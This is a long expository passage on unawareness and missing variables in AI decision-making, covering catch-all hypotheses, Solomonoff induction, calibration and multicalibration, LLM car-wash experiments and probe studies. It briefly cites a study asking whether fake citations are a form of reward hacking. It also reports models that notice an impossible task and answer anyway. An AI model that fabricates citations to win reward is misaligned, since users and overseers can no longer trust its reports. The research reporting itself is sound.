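| Likelihood of five positives under the catch-all | Resulting probability of a careless kitchen |
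|---|---|
| 1 (every test is bound to be positive) | about 1.6% |
| 1/32 (each test is a coin toss) | about 34% |
| 0 | almost 100% |

She cannot use the catch-all to choose a row, because it covers contaminated strips, a prank by a rival restaurant and countless other explanations that have nothing in common except that they are not on her list. For the same reason, it has no utility of its own. New strips, for example, would help if the old ones were contaminated but not if a rival were playing a prank. A decision rule can still include a catch-all, but only if someone assigns it a payoff.

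Some comparisons do not depend on the catch-all. Wenmackers and Romeijn leave its prior and likelihood as symbols without values, and the symbols cancel when the inspector compares the two listed hypotheses. She can therefore conclude that a careless kitchen is now about three million times as probable as a careful one. She can also see that both hypotheses made the results very improbable, which is a good reason to look for a third. Once she has thought of contaminated strips, she can split that hypothesis off from the catch-all, leaving a smaller catch-all.

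In ordinary Bayesian learning, an agent whose list of hypotheses includes the true one will eventually make the same predictions as that hypothesis. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's scheme loses this guarantee because of its flexibility, and proposes a modified scheme that keeps a version of the guarantee.

De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* gives the most thorough defence of catch-alls. Critics argue that because nobody knows what a catch-all contains, nobody can give it a reasonable probability. She replies with the example of someone who receives a wrapped book and has thought only of novels and poetry. If the giver loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to think the book is something else. Physicists who know how many past theories have failed may likewise expect today's to fail. She adds that assigning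 probabilities to ordinary hypotheses can be just as hard.

She is right that a catch-all can have a well-founded probability. The recipient may be 80% sure that the book is neither a novel nor poetry. But they can't tell from this how long the book is likely to be or whether they will enjoy it, and the food inspector needs that kind of information to update and act.

De Canson also does not reduce unawareness to probability. She describes an agent's state of mind as the propositions the agent entertains and its confidence in each. When awareness grows, the propositions change, as old ones split into finer ones. For example, "something else" may split into "short stories" and "something else still", or every genre may split into hardbacks and paperbacks.

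The missing supplement field resembles the example of hardbacks and paperbacks. Without the field, the system's two outcomes already cover every case, so a catch-all for "neither" would be empty, and no probability placed on it could represent the supplement. A catch-all hypothesis that the drug's success rate is not a constant 70% could still help. It might make the system more cautious, but it would not lead the system to ask about supplements.

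### A prior over every program

A more ambitious sceptic would put every hypothesis on the list from the start. *Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, predicts the next bit in a sequence of zeros and ones by averaging over all computable hypotheses, meaning all those whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Each hypothesis *i* gives a probability μᵢ(x) to the sequence x seen so far and has a prior weight *w*ᵢ, which is usually larger for hypotheses that a short program can express. The average is

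ξ(x) = *w*₁μ₁(x) + *w*₂μ₂(x) + *w*₃μ₃(x) + …

In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) explains why this works so well in theory. A predictor's total *log loss* is the sum of −log₂ of the probability it gave to each bit that actually came next. Since the average ξ(x) is always at least *w*ᵢμᵢ(x), its total loss exceeds that of hypothesis *i* by at most −log₂ *w*ᵢ. For a hypothesis with a prior weight of 1/1,024, the difference is at most 10 bits, however long the sequence.

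If everything a hospital records is encoded as a string of bits, and supplement use affects those records in any computable way, then some program in the average already takes it into account. The agent would never have to add a hypothesis, only shift weight between those it had. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the computable hypotheses include essentially every environment that science deals with, because scientific models consist of precise rules. An agent with all these hypotheses would therefore seem to be aware of every possibility. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, presents Solomonoff's approach as completing the Bayesian framework, since it settles both which hypotheses to include and how to weight them.

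The bound on log loss holds for any sequence, so the average would do nearly as well as any computable predictor even if nature is not computable. A bigger problem is that the agent itself is not computable.

Sterkenburg gives a short version of an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. If some program eventually learned to predict every computable sequence, we could build a new sequence by running the program at each step and choosing a next bit to which it gives a probability of one half or less. This sequence would be computable, because we generate it by running the program, but the program would never learn to predict it. Therefore no program can learn every computable pattern, and the average over all computable hypotheses is not computable. Solomonoff and the mathematician Leonid Levin tried to avoid the problem with a wider class of hypotheses, including some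 that a machine can only approximate. Sterkenburg argues that this attempt also fails, because of a more general form of Putnam's argument.

Every AI system that anyone can build is a program, so there are computable patterns that it will never learn. This is also true of a system that approximates the ideal. If it considers only programs up to a certain length and runs each for a limited time, for instance, its list of hypotheses is finite and omits any program that is too long or too slow.

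Which programs count as short depends on the programming language, so different languages give different priors. Defenders of Solomonoff prediction reply that the differences disappear as data accumulate. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that this reply conflicts with relying on computable approximations, because they do not always converge in this way. The choice of language may therefore keep affecting a real system's predictions, however much data it collects.

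Solomonoff's predictor is also separate from the sequence it predicts, whereas real agents are part of the world they model. A dosing system's prescriptions affect which patients recover and what the staff write down, so a complete hypothesis about the hospital would have to include the dosing system and its calculations. If the system were Solomonoff's uncomputable average, no computable hypothesis could describe a hospital that contained it, and the true hypothesis would be missing from the list. If the system is an ordinary program, simulating the whole hospital, itself included, takes more computing than it has. Putnam's sequence also becomes a practical threat, because a competitor with a copy of the predictor can run it and then do whatever it rates as unlikely.

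The sceptic is therefore right only about an ideal agent that nobody can build. A designer who approximates this agent has to choose which hypotheses the system will compute, and may leave out the one that matters.

### Ranges of probabilities

Some decision theorists represent an agent's beliefs by a set of probability functions instead of a single one. This suits ambiguity, also called Knightian uncertainty. Suppose the blank-field system can only narrow the share of patients who take the supplement to between 20% and 60%. The drug's success rate is then between 54% and 78%. The alternative works for 60% of patients, so the system cannot determine which is better.

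The system can still work out that phoning the patient is a good idea. If a share *s* of patients take the supplement, asking first gives an average success rate of 90% − 30% × *s*, which is between 72% and 84% here. For every *s* in the range, asking beats prescribing the drug to everyone by at least 6 percentage points and prescribing the alternative to everyone by at least 12. The system can calculate this because it has the same four states as before, and only their probabilities have become less precise.

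The no-field system could also replace its 70% with a range, such as 30% to 90%, that would include the true success rate however popular the supplement became. But the range would also include 60%, so it would not determine when the system should switch to the alternative. Widening the range would not help the system work out what to ask, either.

Ranges combine more naturally with a catch-all. De Canson thinks this approach deserves attention, and Wenmackers and Romeijn's use of symbols without values is one form of it. If the food inspector allows the catch-all any likelihood from 0 to 1, her probability that the kitchen is careless ranges from about 1.6% to almost 100%. That range accurately reflects how little she knows, but she still has to think of the contaminated strips herself.

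### False models and missing variables

A system is *misspecified* when every hypothesis to which it assigns positive probability is false. Unawareness often leads to misspecification, but either can occur without the other.

Suppose a designer gives the blank-field system only models in which the drug works equally well with and without the supplement. The system represents both variables and can express the claim that supplement takers do worse, but it gives that claim probability zero. It is misspecified because all its models are false, but it is aware of everything relevant. It would pass Schipper's test for awareness by betting that supplement takers will do as well as everyone else, though it would lose money on the bet.

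The no-field system, by contrast, is unaware but not misspecified as long as one patient in three takes the supplement. Its only hypothesis, that the drug works for 70% of patients, is true. Li proves a general result of this kind for what she calls *pure unawareness*, in which an agent leaves out a variable without assuming anything about its value. The agent then gives the events it can describe the same probabilities it would give them if it were fully aware, so more data would reveal no error. When the supplement becomes more popular, the 70% hypothesis becomes false and the system is misspecified as well as unaware, although nothing inside it has changed.

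Researchers who study learning agents also call misspecification *non-realizability*, often with self-reference in mind, as when an agent is too small to model a world that contains it. A theory that solved this problem would not eliminate unawareness, because agents are also unaware of many hypotheses that are not about them. For example, the no-field system cannot represent "The drug works less well for people who take the supplement," even though this hypothesis is short, easy to compute and does not refer to any dosing system.

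## What it means for a trained model to be unaware

A planner that works from a hand-written list of variables is unaware of everything not on the list. A large language model has no such list, and its training text covers almost every concept people write about, so it can explain, for example, why a dosing form should ask about supplements. If the same model recommends a drug without asking about supplements, it is less clear whether "unaware" is the right word, or what the model lacks.

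### Agents with a fixed task description

Kaur, Lyu and Shah think many agents built on language models treat ignorance only as uncertainty about variables in the task description, which would make these agents similar to the planner. Drawing on Kerwin's 1993 work on ignorance, they list failures that confidence estimates miss: errors mistaken for knowledge, know-how nobody has put into words, questions that social norms discourage, and the suppression of unwelcome information. They also warn that decisive action can destroy the evidence of a mistake. For instance, a dosing system that gives every patient the drug collects no more data on the alternative.

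A position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rates six kinds of agent on four categories of knowledge and ignorance. In this paper, an *unknown known* is something a person knows but has not put into words, such as a preference they express only when an assistant asks about it.

| Kind of agent | Known knowns | Known unknowns | Unknown knowns | Unknown unknowns |
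|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search tools that anticipate what a user needs | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Recommenders that predict the next item | Yes | No | No | No |
| Web, computer-use and robot agents | Yes | No | No | No |
| Language-model agents that plan and use tools | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Conversational agents that take the initiative | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Systems that clarify a problem jointly with the user | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

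These entries are the authors' own judgements, and some are debatable. The row for web agents cites OpenAI's WebGPT, which searched the web for answers to questions. A question that has yet to be answered is a known unknown, but the row doesn't credit web agents with known unknowns.

Kaur and colleagues want agents to keep taking the initiative, but with less *commitment* as their grasp of the situation weakens, meaning that their actions should be less consequential and easier to undo. This requires some sign that the grasp is weak, which they leave unspecified. For a language model, the sign may depend on whether a relevant variable is missing from the model's concepts or only from the task description.

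### Four places to lose a variable

| What happens to the variable | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| It never reaches the input | The notes do not mention supplements | Asking the patient |
| The model does not encode it | The notes give a brand name that is newer than the model, and nothing inside the model links it to the supplement | Telling the model what the product is |
| The model encodes it but does not use it | The model's internal states reflect the supplement, but it recommends what it would have recommended anyway | Prompting the model to use it, or changing the network |
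| The model considers it and sets it aside | The model writes that the supplement is unimportant and recommends the drug | Correcting the judgement |

A dosing system whose input form has no field for supplements is unaware of them, because the form determines which states the system can represent. A language model given the same incomplete input may still be aware of supplements, since it can bring them up itself and ask. A model that does not encode supplement use is fully unaware of it. A model that encodes supplement use without using that information is closer to a person who knows the colour of her phone but isn't thinking about it. A model that considers supplement use and wrongly dismisses it is aware of it but has made an error.

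Models often fail to ask for clarification even when they can tell that something is missing. *It noticed your question couldn't be answered. Then it answered* (2026) reports an experiment in which Jinyan Su and Claire Cardie gave ambiguous requests to ten models. When the researchers asked directly whether a request was ambiguous, the models often recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When the models responded normally, even those that asked most often asked a clarifying question only about 5% of the time. Similarly, a Stanford-led team deleted the correct option from medical exam questions, and five frontier models still picked an answer to 55–81% of them.

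It is harder to show that a model does not encode a variable at all. Researchers look for variables with *probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's internal states (the numbers it computes between input and output). A common score for a probe is *AUROC*, the chance that it ranks a random item with the property above a random item without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a probe that separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.947 but scored only 0.434 on a model's citations. A probe of the same type, trained on citations, scored 0.886. Anyone who had stopped after the first probe might have concluded that the model encoded nothing about whether its citations were genuine.

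### The car-wash question

In February 2026 a Mastodon user named Kévin told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four told him to walk, although the car has to be at the car wash. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that people discussing this online connected it to the *frame problem*, the classic difficulty in artificial intelligence of how a system can work out which unstated facts matter. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the problem in 1969.

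Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, conducted for the company Opper, put the question to each model once, and 11 answered "drive". In a second test of ten runs per model, five answered "drive" every time and 33 never did. Of 10,000 people asked the same question, 71.5% chose "drive". Some models gave the correct answer for reasons unrelated to the car's location. Perplexity's Sonar models gave the reason that walking burns calories, and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres.

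A model can also answer correctly because it always favours the cautious option. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tested for this with 100 pairs of scenarios. The scenarios in each pair differ by a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, which determines whether an unstated constraint applies. At least four of five human raters agreed on the right action in each version. A model that uses the constraint should change its answer between the two. When the constraint was absent, the ten models tested still acted as if it applied in 12–39% of trials, compared with 10% for the raters. Claude Opus 4.6 was always right when the constraint applied, but chose the cautious action 18% of the time when it did not.

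The models still struggled when an object had to be at the destination, as with the car wash. When the trip was across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose driving only 46% of the time on average. These were the versions available in July 2026, and newer models may do better.

The original wording is no longer a good test, because models can find discussions of it. In an informal poll by Opper, all six models answered "drive", but one had switched after seeing the others' answers and cited web pages about the test. When Opper put the same question inside computer code, 15 of 26 models answered "walk". Surrounding text can also change the answer. According to *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "drive" in all 100 trials with a short prompt that set out reasoning steps. When the same steps were placed inside two longer prompts,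 it answered "drive" in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other.

### A constraint with too little weight

Li, Zhang and colleagues also asked seven open models whether to walk or drive to car washes and coffee shops between 10 metres and 100 kilometres away. The models' preference for walking faded with distance along much the same curve for both destinations, but the car wash curve was shifted toward driving by a roughly constant amount. In six models the shift was too small to outweigh a short distance, and they switched to driving to the car wash only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. If the need for the car had settled the matter, they would have favoured driving there at every distance. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving even at 10 metres, mainly because it had little preference for walking in the first place.

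So the constraint does affect the answer, but not enough. "Encoded but unused" is therefore a matter of degree, at least for these models.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, used a probe on the internals of two open models to distinguish prompts where a constraint applied from prompts where it did not. The probe's accuracy was 94.5% in Qwen3-14B and 88% in GPT-OSS-20B. But the strength of the probe's signal correlated only weakly with how strongly the model favoured the right answer (0.13 and 0.22).

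They then tried *activation patching*, which means copying an internal state from one run of a model into another. They took the state from a prompt that spelled out the constraint and inserted it into a run where the constraint applied but the prompt did not mention it. In Qwen3-14B, this multiplied the odds of the right answer over the tempting one by about 600 on average and had little effect on prompts where the constraint was absent. In GPT-OSS-20B, it changed almost nothing.

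Li, Krishnan and Padman's evidence does not establish their conclusion that the models know the constraint but fail to use it in the decision. The copied state came from a prompt that stated the constraint, so copying it may have added information instead of helping the model use what it already had. Their main results also don't include a classifier that sees only the words of the prompts, which might separate the two groups as well. They patched only one layer at one position, so GPT-OSS-20B may use the information elsewhere. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) makes the general point that finding a variable in a network, or changing the output by altering the network's states, does not establish that the network uses that variable.

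### Questions with false premises

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) compares probes with direct questions on a different kind of problem. It uses CREPE, a collection of questions from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, about a quarter of which contain a false assumption. Wagner took 500 questions with a false assumption and 500 without one, and tested how well various signals in five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters distinguished the two groups.

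| Signal | AUROC across the five models |
|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its answer, read by a trained classifier | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is sound | 0.43–0.67 |
| The words of the question alone | 0.59 |
| A trained probe of internal states | 0.69–0.73 |
| A simpler probe based on the difference between group averages | 0.74–0.78 |

On SelfAware, another set of answerable and unanswerable questions, Wagner's probes scored 0.97–0.99, but a classifier given only the words scored 0.87. The CREPE questions all come from the same forum and similar dates, so their wording is less predictive, and the probes still outperform a words-only classifier.

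Trained probes often do only slightly better than direct questioning. In the largest model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.67 for asking. The gap was widest in Qwen2.5-3B, which called nearly every question sound. A better way of asking might also narrow the gap. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found, on a task of checking answers, that most of the apparent advantage of probes came from a badly placed cut-off, and that the model's output already contained most of the information. Wagner's results show a similar pattern. Qwen2.5-7B gave sound premises an average score of 0.93 and false ones 0.84, so it rated false premises lower but still mostly accepted them. However, a bad cut-off cannot explain the difference in AUROC, which depends only on how a signal ranks the questions.

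Wagner then tried to use the signal. Under an ordinary prompt, Llama-3.1-8B explicitly challenged none of the 120 false premises in a follow-up test. When told to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound ones, in one case denying that Neosporin is an antibiotic. Wagner next gave the instruction only for the 35% of questions that the probe rated most likely to contain a false premise. The model then challenged 42% of false premises and 14% of sound ones. When Wagner instead chose 35% of the questions at random, the model challenged 26% of false premises and 20% of sound ones.

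Someone outside the model can therefore use the internal signal, but Wagner did not test whether the model itself uses it. The results are consistent with two explanations. The model may encode that a premise is false without acting on it, or it may encode something else that tends to accompany false premises, such as an unusual topic.

### Where the analogy with implicit knowledge breaks

A model that encodes a constraint without acting on it resembles an agent that has implicit knowledge but no awareness. The model encodes the need for the car but doesn't use that information when choosing. The comparison is useful as a first description, but it fails in several ways.

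In the logic, an agent can implicitly know something that nothing inside it represents, so a model could implicitly know the constraint without any internal trace of it. A probe looks for something much narrower, an internal representation, which can be wrong, whereas knowledge in the logic is always true.

Awareness in the logic is also all or nothing, whereas the distance curves show a constraint that pulls on the answer with varying success.

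The logic has a single notion of explicit knowledge, but a trained model may use something it cannot state. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) tested models on learning a concept from examples. Their predictions on new cases were right 67–83% of the time, but the rules they gave for the concept were right on only 50–63% of the same cases. The models did much better when given the correct rule, so difficulty in following rules does not fully explain the gap. These models were more aware of the concept if awareness means being able to use it than if it means being able to report it.

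### Noticing a problem and carrying on

In Wunderlich's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, and then chose to walk. Wunderlich suggests that models that never give the right answer can't access it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never gave the right answer, but it had written down the relevant consideration.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studied this behaviour with 1,145 tasks that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. Each task included numbers that could lead the model to start calculating. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, but avoided the trap only 54.8% of the time. It noticed the problem and complied anyway on 13.5% of the tasks, compared with 44% for GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model. These rates do not show how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and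 colleagues selected tasks that had already caused failures.

They also report that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2% of the time after recognising a trap, but this figure leaves out the cases where it recognised the trap and refused. With those cases included, the rate is about 56%.

The knowledge was usually available. Wu and colleagues asked four of the models about the underlying fact, without the task, in cases where the model had noticed the trap but complied. Each model gave a sound answer in more than 90% of its cases. Simple instructions to check whether a task was feasible also helped, but every task in the benchmark was impossible, so the results cannot show whether the instructions made models question feasible tasks too.

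A written remark about a problem does not prove that the model weighed it. The sentence about the automatic wash may have influenced the answer no more than an internal signal that the model never put into words. To tell whether the model rejected a consideration or never used it, an experimenter would have to change the consideration and see whether the answer changes too.

### Mentioning the variable

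A version of Dekel and colleagues' test for unawareness could work on language models. The tester would mention a variable in the prompt without giving its value and see whether the model's answer changes. If the model is recommending a drug, for example, the tester could add the sentence "The patient may or may not take a supplement."

The sentence should make no difference to a model that was already giving the supplement its proper weight, and little difference to one that had considered supplements and dismissed them. A model that encodes the supplement's effect but neglects it should change its recommendation or ask for the missing value. A model that does not encode the effect has no reason to do either.

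One objection is that people tend to mention things that matter, so a mention of the supplement is evidence that the patient takes it. If the mention leads the blank-field dosing system to raise its probability that the patient takes the supplement from one third to above one half, the system will switch to the alternative, even though it was aware of the supplement all along.

How evidence is presented can also change a model's decisions without adding any relevant facts. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) describes a test on borderline cases in which evidence of a possible problem appeared either as vague background information or as a report that someone might discover. Switching from the first to the second reversed 48–80% of decisions across four models, although the probability and severity of the problem stayed the same.

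The natural control is to mention an irrelevant variable, such as the patient's eye colour, in the same way. Mentioning eye colour also hints that the speaker thinks something matters. If it changes the answer as often as mentioning supplements does, the test has detected sensitivity to prompting and not unawareness of supplements.

Li, Zhang and colleagues ran a closely related experiment. They added either a relevant clause, such as one saying that a couch is far too heavy to carry, or an irrelevant one of similar length about its grey fabric cover. The irrelevant clauses changed accuracy by less than 3 percentage points. Accuracy was up to 16 points higher with the relevant clauses than with the irrelevant ones, and the gains were largest in models that often missed the constraint. We would expect this result if the models knew the constraint but neglected it, although the relevant clauses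 stated a fact rather than only mentioning a variable.

Irrelevant sentences can lower a model's accuracy. In experiments by Li, Krishnan and Padman, a neutral sentence lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 82% to 72%, while stating the constraint raised it to 94%. Stating the constraint therefore seems to help by 22 percentage points compared with the neutral sentence but by only 12 compared with the original prompt, so an experimenter needs both comparisons.

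The test should also include cases where the constraint does not apply. Li, Krishnan and Padman tried four prompts that encouraged models to think about prerequisites, and the models then mentioned the hidden prerequisite in most of their responses. Average accuracy rose by 1–4 points where the constraint applied and fell by about 40 points where it did not. Errors by the AI judge that graded the answers may explain part of that fall. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that when the constraint was absent, a judge that had been told the constraint marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. In their own experiment with similar prompts, models chose between two labelled options, so no judge was needed, and three of the four prompts had much smaller effects.

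A full version of the test would mention relevant and irrelevant variables, in cases where the constraint applies and cases where it does not. Mentioning irrelevant variables still cannot rule out that the model changes its answer because a question about a supplement suggests this particular patient takes it. To address this, the experimenter could draw the variable at random from a long list and tell the model so. If the model believes this, the mention gives it no evidence about the patient, and a change of answer is much better evidence that the model had been neglecting the variable.

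## What calibration measures and what it misses

The most common check of a system's probabilities is calibration. A system is *calibrated* if its probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the cases it rates at 70% turn out true. The no-field dosing system's 70% passes this check perfectly, even though the system cannot distinguish patients with a 90% chance from patients with a 30% chance.

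### Scoring the dosing systems

The *Brier score* is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe, which makes the Brier score a *proper scoring rule*.

Suppose every patient gets the drug. The no-field system states 70% each time and scores

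0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

A system that knows whether each patient takes the supplement states 90% or 30%. By the same calculation it scores 0.09 on patients who don't take the supplement and 0.21 on those who do. Its overall score is

2/3 × 0.09 + 1/3 × 0.21 = 0.13

The gap of 0.08 is the variance between the two groups of patients, meaning the average squared distance of their success rates from 70%:

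2/3 × (0.9 − 0.7)² + 1/3 × (0.3 − 0.7)² = 0.08

Both systems are perfectly calibrated, so a calibration check would not reveal the gap between them. Under log loss, the gap is about 0.27 bits per patient, which is the amount of information the supplement entry provides about the outcome.

### Three parts of a score

The same calculation works for any forecaster. Let S be the probability the system states for a patient and Q the true success rate among patients with the same record. A share Q of those patients improve, so their average squared error is

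Q(1 − S)² + (1 − Q)S² = (S − Q)² + Q(1 − Q)

Now take all the patients who receive the same stated probability S, and let C be their overall success rate, which is the average of Q among them. If we write S − Q as (S − C) + (C − Q) and square it, the cross term averages to zero because Q averages to C. Over all patients, the Brier score is therefore the sum of three averages:

- *Calibration error*, the average of (S − C)², is the mismatch between stated probabilities and frequencies.
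- *Grouping loss*, the average of (C − Q)², comes from giving the same number to patients whose records imply different chances.
- *Irreducible noise*, the average of Q(1 − Q), would remain even if the system stated the correct rate for every record.

| System | Calibration error | Grouping loss | Irreducible noise | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supplement field, states 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
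| No supplement field, states 80% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Records the supplement but ignores it, states 70% | 0 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Uses the supplement entry, states 90% or 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The two systems that state 70% make identical predictions and have the same score. But the 0.08 counts as grouping loss if the form has a supplement field and as irreducible noise if it does not.

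*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) derives this decomposition for all proper scoring rules and then adds a hidden variable. If Π is the success rate given the full state of the world, the noise term splits further into the average of (Q − Π)² plus the average of Π(1 − Π). For the no-field system, this is 0.21 = 0.08 + 0.13. Knowing the full state would remove the 0.08, so the whole noise term is "irreducible" only for someone limited to the recorded features.

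They also work out what *recalibration* can fix. Recalibration replaces each stated probability with a corrected one, such as turning every 80% into 70%. This removes calibration error but can't reduce grouping loss, because patients who shared a number before still share one afterwards. In their example, half of all cases have a 90% chance and half a 10% chance. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but has a grouping loss of 0.16. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) mentions earlier advice to train a new model in such cases, and looks for ways to prevent the loss. A new model would help the system that ignores its supplement field but not the no-field system, whose grouping loss is already zero.

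### How a missing variable passes for chance

Machine learning researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) describes *aleatoric* uncertainty as the result of randomness, as with a coin toss, and *epistemic* uncertainty as the result of ignorance. Its example of the latter is someone who doesn't know whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. That person might give each meaning a 50% chance, as they would each side of a coin, but a dictionary would give them the answer. The usual rule is that more information can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

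A learning system has a set of recorded features and a class of hypotheses about how outcomes depend on them. With both held fixed, uncertainty about which hypothesis is best counts as epistemic, and any variation that remains under the best hypothesis counts as chance. The no-field system has only hypotheses in which the drug works for some fixed share of patients. After 10,000 records, its estimate of that share is accurate to within about one percentage point, so its epistemic uncertainty is almost gone. It would attribute nearly all of the 0.21 to chance, including the 0.08 that a phone call to each patient would remove.

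Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes of data points that overlap when plotted by one feature and separate completely once a second feature is added. The overlap looks like aleatoric uncertainty, but it disappears when the description of the data changes.

Recent papers label this kind of gap differently. *JUCAL* (2026) treats it as aleatoric uncertainty that researchers can in practice reduce by measuring more features. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (2025) starts from the full state of the world, so it counts the effect of unobserved features as epistemic. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) also uses the epistemic label for a related problem, a hypothesis class that is too narrow, and notes that the resulting error persists even with infinite data. The epistemic label better describes the missing supplement field, but only someone who already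 knows about the supplement can apply it. The no-field system cannot calculate how much of its 0.21 is due to the supplement.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cover too many different quantities. It proposes starting with a decision and a loss function. Uncertainty is then the loss a system expects from the action it considers best, and the reducible part is how much that loss should fall after some specified new data. Researchers therefore have to say which data they mean. But the system still calculates the expected reduction from its own beliefs, so the system with no field for supplements could not estimate how much a phone call about them would reduce its loss.

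### More data of the same kind

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty conflicts with the usual way of measuring it. In the proof, a system trains only on data from one condition, where outcomes are fair coin flips. It then has to predict the outcome in a second condition, where the outcome is fixed but was determined by a hidden coin flip.

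One observation from the second condition would resolve this uncertainty, but no amount of data from the first would reduce it. All of it counts as epistemic under the standard measure, but none of it does under the standard definition, "reducible with more training data". Young therefore distinguishes uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce from uncertainty that only data from a different source would reduce. A system that gives a probability of 50% in the second condition has made the best possible forecast from its data, and calibration checks detect no error.

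Young's system is uncertain, not unaware, because its model includes the hidden coin flip. If the model treated the outcome in the second condition as an ordinary coin toss, it would make the same forecast but classify all its uncertainty as aleatoric. The measure can count a hidden variable as a source of ignorance only if the model includes that variable.

Engineers often estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree. Young tested this method on a noisier version of the problem, where the correct value was 0.368 (in natural-log units). Disagreement among eight networks fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, because they had all learned the same hedged forecast.

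*Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) describes a similar problem when networks make the same mistake. An ensemble was trained on data with a rapidly oscillating, almost noiseless region and a smooth, noisy one. The networks failed to learn the oscillations but agreed with one another, so the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty in that region was low and its estimate of noise was far too high. The noise a network estimates is the true noise plus the squared error of its prediction, just as the no-field system's 0.21 is 0.13 plus 0.08.

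A larger or better-trained network might learn the oscillations, but no network can recover supplement use from records that contain no trace of it. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds and checking for bias separately, using held-out data or expert judgement. Expert judgement is the better choice for a missing field, because held-out records would lack it too.

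### Calibration on every subgroup

Calibration is a guarantee about averages, so a system can be calibrated overall while being too optimistic for one group and too pessimistic for another. *Multicalibration*, which *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced, requires calibration within every group in a stated collection, and the groups may overlap. A standard way to achieve it is to correct one group at a time:

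1. Choose the groups to protect, each defined by recorded features.
2. Look for a group and a stated probability where the frequency is clearly different from that probability.
3. Change the stated probability for those cases to the observed frequency.
4. Repeat until no clear mismatch remains.

The process ends because each correction lowers the Brier score, which can't go below zero. For the system that records the supplement but ignores it, the first correction might change the probability for supplement takers from 70% to 30%, which lowers the score by about 0.053. Changing the probability for everyone else from 70% to 90% lowers it by another 0.027. Together, the corrections remove the grouping loss of 0.08.

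The collection of groups can be very large. According to *Online Multivalid Learning* (2021), the data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. The 2017 paper considers the extreme case, where the collection includes every group that an efficient computation could identify from the features. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) adds that multicalibration over a rich enough collection, unlike ordinary calibration, also guarantees good predictions by other measures.

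None of these guarantees covers groups outside the collection, and the no-field system cannot define the group "takes the supplement". Other features may partly stand in for it. Suppose the form records age, there are equal numbers of older and younger patients, and half of the older patients take the supplement compared with one in six of the younger ones. A system multicalibrated by age would give 60% for older patients and 80% for younger ones. Its Brier score would be 0.20, so it would recover only 0.01 of the 0.08. *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (2024) notes more generally that listing subgroups by their features assumes that those features can approximate the unobserved groups.

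### When the share of supplement users changes

If two-thirds of patients take the supplement, the drug works for 50% of them. The system without the supplement field still predicts 70%, so its calibration error rises from zero to (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04 and its Brier score from 0.21 to 0.29. The system that uses the field still predicts 90% or 30%, and both figures are still correct. Its Brier score rises from 0.13 to 0.17 only because more patients now take the supplement, and their outcomes are harder to predict.

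More generally, if a share *s* of patients take the supplement, the no-field system's calibration error is 0.36 × (*s* − 1/3)². The error was zero only because the share had not changed since the system collected its data. A system multicalibrated by age would also become miscalibrated if supplement use rose within each age group.

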